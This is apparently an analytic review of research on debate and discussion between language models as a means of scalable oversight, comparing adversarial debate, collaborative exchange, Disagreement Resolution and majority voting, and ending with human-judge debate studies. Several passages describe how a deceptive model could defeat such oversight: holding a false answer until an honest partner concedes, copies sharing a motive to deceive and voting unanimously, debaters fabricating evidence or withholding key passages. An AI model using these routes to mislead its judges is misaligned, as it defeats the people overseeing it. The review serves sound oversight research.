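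Chen and colleagues measure what a message adds to a collaborative exchange by the mutual information between the message and the right answer, given everything the judge has already seen. This is how much the message reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average. With two possible answers, the uncertainty is 1 bit when the judge gives one of them a 50% chance of being right, and about 0.85 bits at 73%. The judge reads the whole transcript, including whatever the models still dispute. Chen and colleagues conclude that collaborative exchange has the lowest error rate of the three methods or ties for it, that consensus-seeking discussion comes next, and that adversarial debate offers no guarantee.

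### How much the definitions decide

This ordering depends partly on which equilibria Chen and colleagues count, since a game can have several. They score adversarial debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and the other two at the one that is best for the judge. They call the result a worst case and accept that it is compatible with experiments in which debate helped judges.

Assuming that models have a collaborative incentive also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a judge will learn something from models that make their messages as informative as possible. But a prompt cannot guarantee that models will do this, and even an honest model may misjudge how good its evidence is.

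A more basic problem is that the judge in this theory cannot check anything. The verdict depends only on the first answers and the debaters' words, so a liar can say whatever an honest debater could say. In the invoice debate, the judge could open an invoice, and nothing the debaters said could change the amount on it. The 2018 argument for debate depends on the judge being able to make this kind of check. The babbling result is therefore most worrying for disputes that never reach a claim the judge can verify.

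The filter is also a pessimistic picture of agreement. If A and B each took the other's evidence into account, both would reach 8 to 3 and agree on "error", and the judge could accept their answer. Agreement does harm when the models reach it by dropping the disputed point. We can find out how often they do that only by running experiments.

### Finding errors in other models' answers

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of exchange on RealMistake, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether an older model's response contains an error. The older model had one of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, or saying whether a factual question is answerable. Each task has 140 responses by GPT-4, of which about 62% contain an error.

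The first debater was either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, and the same model also served as the judge. Each was paired with three second debaters: Mistral Small, DeepSeek-R1 and the other of the two, for six pairs in total. The models in a pair often made different mistakes. A judge that settled every disagreement correctly would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

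Under the collaborative prompt, each model still defends an assigned answer, but it must aim for the truth, run two to four decisive tests on both answers, and quote the requirements it relies on. It must also state the opponent's strongest correct point, name one way its own argument could fail, and give a confidence level. A program checks the quotes. Removing the quote checks, confidence levels and self-criticism together lowered the score by less than one point, so most of the benefit seems to come from instructing the models to aim for the truth.

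The main measure is F2, a relative of the F1 score that gives more weight to recall. With precision P and recall R for the class "error", it is 5PR/(4P + R). Chen and colleagues chose it because a missed error is worse than a false alarm when the aim is to catch errors. They ran four of the pairs ten times each, with these average F2 scores:

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Adversarial debate | Consensus-seeking discussion | Collaborative exchange |
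|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative exchange beat adversarial debate by 12 to 37 points, but consensus-seeking discussion by only 0.6 to 2.6. On the two evenly matched pairs, it beat the better model working alone by a little over 2 points. When paired with the weaker Mistral Small, Llama gained about as much, but GPT-4o-mini did worse than it did alone. The first version of the work, *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (October 2025), gave a single headline figure of 19% for the lead over adversarial debate.

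The transcripts fit the theory fairly well. Adversarial debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. In consensus-seeking discussion, models often repeated each other nearly word for word, and how they settled a disagreement had little to do with who was right. An independent rater found the largest share of well-supported claims in the collaborative transcripts.

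F2 makes these results look better than they are. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a judge who marked every response as wrong would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.62. That judge would score 89, which is higher than every figure in the table.

A judge's F1 and F2 scores together determine how many responses it rejected. In a single run on the maths task with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the judge in the collaborative condition rejected 135 of the 140 responses, including all 87 wrong ones and 48 of the 53 good ones. In adversarial debate, the same judge rejected 84 responses, 56 of which were wrong. The F2 score is 90 for collaboration and 65 for debate. Judge accuracy is closer, at 66% and 58%, and rejecting every response would have given 62%.

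Adversarial debate still did badly. When GPT-4o-mini debated DeepSeek-R1 about answerability, it rejected only 20 responses as judge, half of them wrongly, and missed 77 of the 87 errors. Its accuracy was 38%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, compared with 63% in the collaborative condition. These results are good evidence that telling these models to win made the judge worse, but weak evidence that collaboration taught the judge to tell good responses from bad ones.

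Part of the gap could come from a difference in procedure. The collaborative protocol skips the exchange when the models' first answers agree. Adversarial debate, as originally specified, covers every question, so even when both models find an error, one has to argue that there is none. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran adversarial debate only on questions where the first answers differed. It improved, but still fell short of collaborative exchange for every pair of models, even when the collaborative exchange covered every question.

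They also swapped the judge, which changed the average F2 by 0.03 points for collaborative exchange and 22.88 points for adversarial debate. The stability of collaborative exchange is encouraging, because a judge's weaknesses matter less if the transcript is balanced. But in the main experiments the judge was always one of the debaters' own models, so the only stronger model it might have supervised was the other debater's.

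One smaller test used a weaker judge, Mistral 7B, which read an exchange between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Its average F2 across the tasks was 74 after a collaborative exchange and 53 after an adversarial debate. One copy of GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82. Two copies of a model have little new information to exchange, and Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to pair different models.

Outside error detection, collaborative exchange has an inconsistent advantage. On grade-school maths, two small models in a collaborative exchange did no better than one of them alone. On 30 harder competition problems, they solved 6 at the largest budget, compared with 4 for the better model alone and 1 for adversarial debate. These numbers are too small to conclude much from. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may be better at judging, deceiving,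 or both.

*From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. It compares unstructured debate with a structured format that sorts contributions into defined types, using 45 tasks. The structured format scored 8.24 for quality and unstructured debate scored 7.75, but the difference could be due to chance. The structured format was clearly ahead on the 40 non-routine tasks, by 0.95 points, but on the 5 routine tasks it scored 5.39 to unstructured debate's 8.58. Simple voting scored higher than both overall, at 8.78.

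### Letting the models settle it themselves

Jiang and colleagues go further than Chen's group and let the models change their answers. They also start from a different complaint about debate. A weak judge who has to choose between two sophisticated arguments may do little better than a coin flip, however honest the arguments are. Human mediators deal with disputes differently. They help the parties find the point their disagreement depends on and work it out themselves. *Disagreement Resolution*, as the protocol is called, gives that task to the models:

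1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and list their reasoning in four or five steps. The exchange goes ahead only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument, or that neither does.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
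4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. The judge reads the models' final positions and decides, relying on whether the reasoning is coherent. It may overrule the models even if they agree.

One question used a puzzle in which the goal is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and asked for the correct intermediate result. The answer is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Claude Sonnet 4 found this. GPT-4o answered 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. In the first turn, each model adopted the other's answer, and in the second they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o returned to 3/7 and Claude stayed there, pointing out that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the four numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had chosen 6 when working alone but now accepted 3/7. In an adversarial debate on the same question, Claude had to keep its answer throughout.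 It made the same objection in the fourth round and won.

The main experiment used 620 questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The questions came from three very hard tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the adversarial condition, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In another control, both models argued for their answers over five turns without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge read both. Judge accuracy, averaged over tests and judges, was as follows:

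| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat adversarial debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and model pair. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%, and judges who read the debates did no better than that on average. They did better after reading two separate arguments than after reading the same models argue with each other.

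The pairs performed very differently, which the average doesn't show. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 reached better answers together than either did alone, but GPT-4o and Claude did not, and the judge would have done better with their separate arguments. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude together answered less than 40% of the questions correctly, though Claude alone had answered 64% of the same questions correctly. Most of those discussions ended in an agreement trap, with both models agreeing on the wrong answer.

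The models' switching rates help explain this. GPT-4o switched in 86% of its moves from a right answer and 87% of its moves from a wrong one, so whether it switched barely depended on whether it was right. Kimi K2 switched in 27% of its moves from a right answer and 48% from a wrong one, so a switch was some evidence that its original answer was wrong.

The models' confidence ratings were little help. Jiang and colleagues count "high" as 75% and take the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the model's answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). They report scores near 0.1 for moves that ended on the right answer and 0.5 for the others, and conclude that the models are well calibrated when they move towards the truth. But a model that always gave "high" would get nearly the same scores, 0.06 and 0.56. Across all moves, the four models average between 0.24 and 0.27,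 and a model that always gave 50% would score 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues prove that their protocol beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. For models with a calibration score of β, the proof guarantees that they agree on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β. This bound falls to zero at β = 0.125, and the measured scores are too high for it to guarantee anything. The proof therefore does not explain the protocol's lead over debate in the experiments.

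To test whether the protocol simply follows the stronger model in each pair, Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model was right about half the time. Their protocol was still ahead in 11 of 12 combinations, often by more than before, so the models were doing more than deferring to the one with the better record.

### Who is deciding?

The judge contributed almost nothing to this success. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The reported judge accuracy therefore mostly measures how often two strong models agree on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that when the models nearly always agree, the judge's ability hardly affects the result. They present this as an advantage because a weak judge does as well as a strong one.

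The judge's tendency to accept nearly everything the models agree on is an advantage for improving answers, but a serious drawback for oversight, because the judge is not checking the models. Jiang and colleagues also hope that when the models fail to agree, their exchange will leave the judge a clearer and narrower dispute. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models failed to agree on only 12 questions, too few to show whether this works.

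Debate did better than Disagreement Resolution when the judge was stronger. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did without help. On the exchanges between GPT-4o and Claude, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judge, while debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. These are small differences on one pair of models, but they suggest that a judge who can follow an argument benefits from hearing it contested.

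### When deceiving pays

Supporters of debate can accept all these results and still object that they only show how models behave when they are willing to cooperate. Debate was meant for cases where a model would gain by deceiving the judge and asking it to be truthful would have no effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say both protocols are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test this.

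Disagreement Resolution may be more vulnerable to a lying model than adversarial debate is. In an adversarial debate, an honest model cannot concede, and it gains by exposing the lie. In Disagreement Resolution, a liar would only have to keep its answer until the honest model adopted it, and then the judge would hear no objection. GPT-4o gave up the right answer in 86% of its moves even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

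A side experiment on GPQA comes closest to testing this. Jiang and colleagues made one model more persuasive by generating up to four messages and sending the one most convincing to the other model. In other runs, they told a model to flatter its partner or to resist agreement. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 71% in all of these runs. The protocol is thus fairly robust to rhetoric, but none of these changes created an incentive to defend an answer known to be false.

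Supporters of collaboration reply that telling models to win can cause the deception that debate is supposed to solve. In Chen's experiments, models made up more evidence when told to defend a side than when told to look for the truth. If today's models are mostly honest and sometimes mistaken, making them compete adds deception. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether honest mistakes or deliberate deception is the greater danger, and the answer may change as models become more capable.

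Scientists have run into a similar limit with adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together that both accept as a fair test. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who had published conflicting findings about whether people commit more strongly to goals they helped to set, designed four joint experiments with Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. The experiments showed why their results had differed. Daniel Kahneman later developed and widely promoted a similar procedure. But Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell have observed that such projects are easiest to arrange where they are least needed, between respectful opponents with testable theories, and hardest between hostile camps that share no standard of evidence. Latham and Erez could also settle their disagreement by experiment, whereas two models usually have only each other's arguments.

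Developers could in principle train models to cooperate instead of relying on a prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the information its messages add, but leave this to future work, and Jiang's group has not trained any models either. On questions with known answers, a developer could estimate that reward by how far each message moves a judge towards the right answer. On questions that nobody can answer, the developer can observe only whether the judge was convinced or whether the models agreed. Rewarding persuasion brings back adversarial debate, and rewarding agreement brings back the kind of shared reward that Irving and colleagues rejected in 2018. Developers would have to hope that models trained to inform on questions with known answers keep doing so when nobody can check.

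## The case for independent answers and a vote

Adversarial debate and collaborative exchange are both based on the assumption that models do better when they read each other's answers. Choi and colleagues challenge that assumption with experiments and a theorem, and they attribute most of the gains from discussion to voting.

### Taking the discussion out

When several copies of a model discuss a question and then vote, the result may be better because they talked or simply because there are several of them. To separate the two effects, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer each question independently, then took a vote. They compared this vote with nine kinds of discussion that started the same way and ended with a vote. The discussions used three arrangements, in which each copy read all the others' answers, each copy read only some of them, or a central copy gathered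 the answers and wrote the update. Each arrangement ran for two, three or five rounds, with prompts much like those of Du and colleagues.

There were seven tests. Two ask for a number (random arithmetic and grade-school word problems), and the other five are multiple-choice, on subjects such as medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using whichever kind of discussion had the best average for that model:

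| Model and tests | One copy | Best discussion | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| – two number tests | 84.3 | 82.3 | 96.5 |
| – five multiple-choice tests | 67.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B, all seven | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| – two number tests | 73.6 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| – five multiple-choice tests | 57.4 | 64.6 | 66.1 |

The vote scored higher overall with both models, though it used five answers per question and a two-round discussion used fifteen. Its lead came largely from the number tests. The two methods were nearly tied on the multiple-choice tests, where discussion scored about a point higher with Qwen and a point and a half lower with Llama.

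Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best discussion scored within half a point of each other on both tests that Choi and colleagues tried. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on all four tests.

Earlier work may have found that discussion beat voting partly because of how researchers extracted the models' answers. When Choi and colleagues used the answer-extraction code from Du's experiments on the word problems, Qwen's discussion scored 75% and its vote 67%, but the code had missed many correct answers. When they instead told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 89% and the vote 94%.

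### Why discussion may add nothing on average

The theorem assumes a simple model of discussion. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a copy has a weight of 3 on the right one and 2 on the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then receives answers from five peers who are each also right 60% of the time. On average, three of them are right and two are wrong, so its expected weights become 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In a particular discussion, its belief in the right answer can rise to 80% if all five peers are right or fall to 30% if all five are wrong, but the rises and falls cancel out on average.

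The expected belief also stays the same with other numbers. Let s be the copy's total weight and p its belief in the right answer, so the right answer has weight ps. After the copy reads n answers, c of them right, its belief is (ps + c)/(s + n). If its peers are right with average probability p, the expected value of c is np, so the expected new belief is (ps + np)/(s + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever a copy's belief matches the average belief of those it hears from. This condition holds when identical copies all read each other. It can fail when each copy reads only its neighbours in a ring, although accuracy in their ring-shaped discussions stayed close to what the theorem predicts.

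Voting averages out independent mistakes. If five copies are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right 68.3% of the time, and with 25 copies this rises to 84.6%. When there are more than two options, voting can work even if each copy is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. For example, if each copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a voting theorem guarantees at least 99% accuracy with 1,000 copies.

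A vote magnifies error in the same way. If each copy gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

The martingale theorem covers only one copy's belief, so it does not by itself rule out that voting after discussion works better than voting before it. In the example, the later vote is slightly less accurate. All five copies start at 3 to 2 and read the same five answers, including their own, so they end up with the same new belief, between 30% and 80%. If they answer again and vote, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% before discussion. Misleading first answers shift all five copies in the same direction, so the second vote cannot average out the error.

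The most important assumption is that a copy counts the answers it reads and ignores the reasons, so a sound proof and a flawed one each add 1 to a weight. Anyone who expects discussion to help expects models to tell the two apart. The theorem shows what follows if they can't, and whether they can is an empirical question.

Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of the five copies over five rounds, and it mostly stayed level. But the fit is looser than it looks in the plots. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round of discussion to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, one copy alone was right 81% of the time, but the average in the first round was only 54%. The theorem predicts no change, so it does not explain the arithmetic result, which was the vote's biggest win. Reading the other answers seems to have made the copies much less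 accurate there.

### When the answers cannot be counted

A vote counts matching answers, such as two copies that both find 595 gems, so it doesn't work for summaries of a news article, which will never match word for word. Choi and colleagues tried discussion on 30 such articles, without a vote for comparison. They scored the best copy in each round by how many words its summary shared with a reference summary. The score barely rose, from 0.276 for the best copy alone to 0.283 after three rounds.

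One way around this is to have a judge choose among the answers. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. For the baseline, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the debate protocol, a separate defender argued for each draft through opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments, and GPT-4o then picked a winner. In two cheaper protocols, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts or scored them against a list of criteria.

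The baseline had a win rate of 82.5%, compared with 13.8% for debate and less than 4% for each of the other two. Debate also used about two and a half times as many tokens as the baseline. Kaushal and Singh found no advantage for debate on hard questions, or on questions where the five drafts differed most.

Debate's low win rate is a poor measure of how it compares with the baseline. A win means that GPT-4o preferred one method's answer to the other's, even though the benchmark includes a reference answer for every question. GPT-4o had also picked the baseline's answer as the best of the five drafts, so as grader it was largely confirming its own choice. Debate could win only if it led GPT-4o to choose a different draft and GPT-4o then preferred that draft again when comparing the two final answers.

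The four win rates also add up to about 100%, which suggests a four-way contest, although Kaushal and Singh describe head-to-head comparisons. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o 68% of the time. The benchmark shows that debate should have to beat the baseline of a capable judge who simply reads the candidates. It does not measure how often either method found the correct answer or test a majority vote.

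### When the voters make the same mistakes

The 68.3% in the example depends on the five copies making their mistakes independently. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how far real models fall short of this independence, using 16 small models as judges. Each judge read a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, then classified the solution as correct or incorrect. The best judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of its 64,824 decisions.

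They then took the five best judges and tried all ten possible juries of three. If three judges are each right 89.5% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. The best jury was right only 89.61% of the time, 0.06 points better than Phi-4 alone.

Shared errors explain the difference. Suppose each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong is then

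ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)r]/K

With r = 0, a jury of three has a third of the variance of a single judge. With r = 1, the term in brackets equals K, so adding judges does not reduce the variance. Choosing judges with different weaknesses would help, but Laddha and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong.

Discussion made these judges worse. In groups of three, they gave verdicts, criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, then took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.0%, while one copy alone scored 87.8%. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a one-word verdict gives models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread. However, all these judges were given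 the reference answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers. Judging a solution without a reference answer is much harder, and discussion might matter more there.

Discussion can also create shared errors. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model discuss questions about knowledge, morality and safety. In a control condition called reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others'. Compared with a vote, discussion improved accuracy by about one point for two of the three models tested, and by a smaller, inconclusive amount for the third. Compared with reflection, it raised the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. In longer, twelve-round discussions, the three copies' answers were together worth little more than one independent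 opinion.

Batra and colleagues tested when the copies changed their answers by interrupting them after they had read the other answers but before they had written any reasoning, and forcing them to answer at once. Among copies of Qwen3.5-9B that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22% in the reflection condition. Much of the reasoning in a discussion thus seems to be written after the decision it supports. The reasoning that copies read still matters, and in these experiments it influenced them more than the bare answers did.

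When three copies of a model agree, their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is right if they reached it before talking to each other. Even then, if they have the same training, they may all have made the same error.

### When discussion can beat the vote

In the martingale model, right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Discussion can raise average accuracy if right answers are more persuasive. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial rule under which a copy that reached the right answer never changed it. Average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote, but the rule needs an answer key. They also tried two rules that don't need one. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the last majority, and in the other, it sometimes adopted the majority's answer. With these rules, Qwen's accuracy after discussion rose to about 76%, just short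 of the 76.9% it got from voting without discussion.

Weighting answers by confidence could have the same effect without an answer key. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10 and give confident answers more weight. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are more often right. In the 3-to-2 example, if a peer's right answer adds 0.8 to a weight and a wrong one adds 0.4, the average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65.5% after one round.

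Models do not reliably meet the condition, as they are often confident when wrong. Zhu and colleagues had to train their models, first to state confidence levels that matched their accuracy and then to use the levels other models stated. After training, discussion beat the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons (two small models on eight tests), by about two points on average. The lead is hard to interpret because the vote apparently came from the untrained models. A vote among the trained models, weighted by their confidence, would have been a fairer comparison.

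Discussion also cannot spread the right answer if no copy has it. Zhu and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers and started the discussion from the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Starting from more varied answers improved most results, but on a broad test of 57 subjects it left both models about two points behind the vote. Choosing answers because they differ discards information about how often each one came up, which a vote relies on.

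A vote is certain to fail when the right answer is in the minority. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the share of such questions "recoverable headroom" and give an exact account of what discussion adds to a vote:

gain = minority answers recovered + new right answers − right answers lost

In one experiment, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from several subjects. The vote was right on 217. On another 35, at least one copy had the right answer but was outvoted. After five rounds of discussion, the group recovered 16 of those 35 and correctly answered 2 questions that no copy had solved at first. It also got 6 wrong that the vote had got right. The net gain of 12 questions raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.3%.

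A group can recover a minority answer only if it considers more than how many members chose each answer. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can do this by showing them reasoning with every mention of the final answer removed. Correct reasoning raised the average log odds of the right answer by 2.0 to 5.5 more than wrong reasoning of the same length, a difference of at least a factor of seven in the odds. This is direct evidence against the assumption that models only count answers.

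The practical gains were smaller. With matched computation, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8% for Qwen3-4B and a vote of 20 answers averaged 71.6%. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of discussion's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Over the other seven sets, the lead averaged 0.8 points.

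Across several groups of Qwen copies, accuracy stopped rising after two or three rounds of discussion. By the fifth round, the copies were unanimous on 96% of questions, up from 66% at the start, and the share of questions on which at least one copy had the right answer had fallen from 84% to 79%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OLMo's copies initially outvoted a right answer on 3% to 6% of the questions. Discussion could have corrected these errors, but every group ended slightly less accurate than its initial vote. Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

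The choice of model may matter as much as the method. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion produced a steady gain with Qwen3-4B but none with the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which behaved roughly as the martingale theorem predicts. Most of the evidence for voting comes from older models. As models get better at checking each other's reasoning, discussion should help more, though stronger models may also make fewer mistakes for it to correct.

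### Choosing an answer and overseeing a model

Nearly all the evidence for voting concerns debate for answer generation, which *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes from debate for oversight. The groups studied by Choi and colleagues, Batra and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues settled on answers without a separate, weaker judge, and their members were not told to win. *DeliberationBench* did have defenders and a judge, but the judge, GPT-4o, was more capable than the models whose drafts it judged. The judges in *SLMJury* had the reference answer. These studies therefore do not refute debate as a means of oversight, but they do give it a baseline, because a judge who hears two models argue could have used the same computation to ask each of them ten times.

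How strongly two models disagree in such arguments may depend more on their prompt than on their positions. In Qian's own experiment, groups of recent models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discussed 50 questions of opinion. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with only 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first.

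Voting's accuracy on these tests does not reveal a weakness it has as a method of oversight. Voting works when mistakes are scattered and the truth is the most common answer, as often happens when models are honestly trying to answer. If copies of one model all had the same reason to deceive, they could give the same false answer. The vote would then be unanimous, and the judge would have no opposing argument to examine.

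## Whether people judge better after reading a debate

Debate is useful for oversight only if judges are right more often after hearing both sides. Opposing arguments could instead change judges' minds from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right, or lead them to side with the better speaker. In 2018, Irving and colleagues left this question for later experiments, and two experiments published in 2022 found no benefit.

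### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the texts and argued for one of the two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three snippets as evidence. A writer earned a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had defended.

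One question was about what shows the humility of Si, a famous space pilot. The right answer is that he doesn't expect anyone to treat him as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a passage in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presented this as indifference to prestige. Both writers quoted the story accurately, so the judge had to work out which passage answered the question.

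The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story but didn't have time to read all of it, and they could click on a snippet to see it in context. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments did not make them more accurate. Judges who said they read the snippets did better than those who didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

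Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because each writer worked alone, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

### Hiding the text from the judge

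In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the same kind of story again but changed the format. Judges could no longer open the story, so the debaters' quotes were their only evidence. The judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop. The debaters were also more skilled, since 12 of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

Judges, who almost always started close to even odds, were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates took fewer rounds on average (2.7, compared with 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%), so the advantage did not come from showing the judge more text.

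The scoring rule deducted points for extra rounds, and a judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so on average only those in debates did better than if they had stopped at the start.

Michael and colleagues also examined every wrong verdict. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, a dishonest consultant withheld a key passage that the judge never managed to extract. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted it. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in a third the judge stopped too soon. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these errors, although better debaters would also be more skilled at defending falsehoods.

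The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy in June, four months after they started collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. They also calculated the p-value as if every session were independent, even though all the participants came from the same pool of 19 people.

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often consultants lie. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the judges' average accuracy of 74% with consultants implies that they were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. At these rates, judges would have matched debate's 84% accuracy if consultants had been honest six times out of seven. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually honest could have done better.

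Debate lost its lead over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human speakers. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

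### Better AI debaters

A year later, AI debaters did help people judge better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive. A program marked each quote as verified if it matched the story word for word. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. AI judges judged the same questions, and neither they nor the people could see the story.

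| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The comparison with consultancy is firmer, because debate's lead was significant both when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions during it (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make people more accurate in debates.

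People were about as accurate after these consultancies as after GPT-4's in 2023, but their accuracy after debates rose from 78% to 88%. Better debaters are probably only part of the explanation. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4 without choosing among drafts, and judges were still more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their prompts, questions or judges may also have made a difference.

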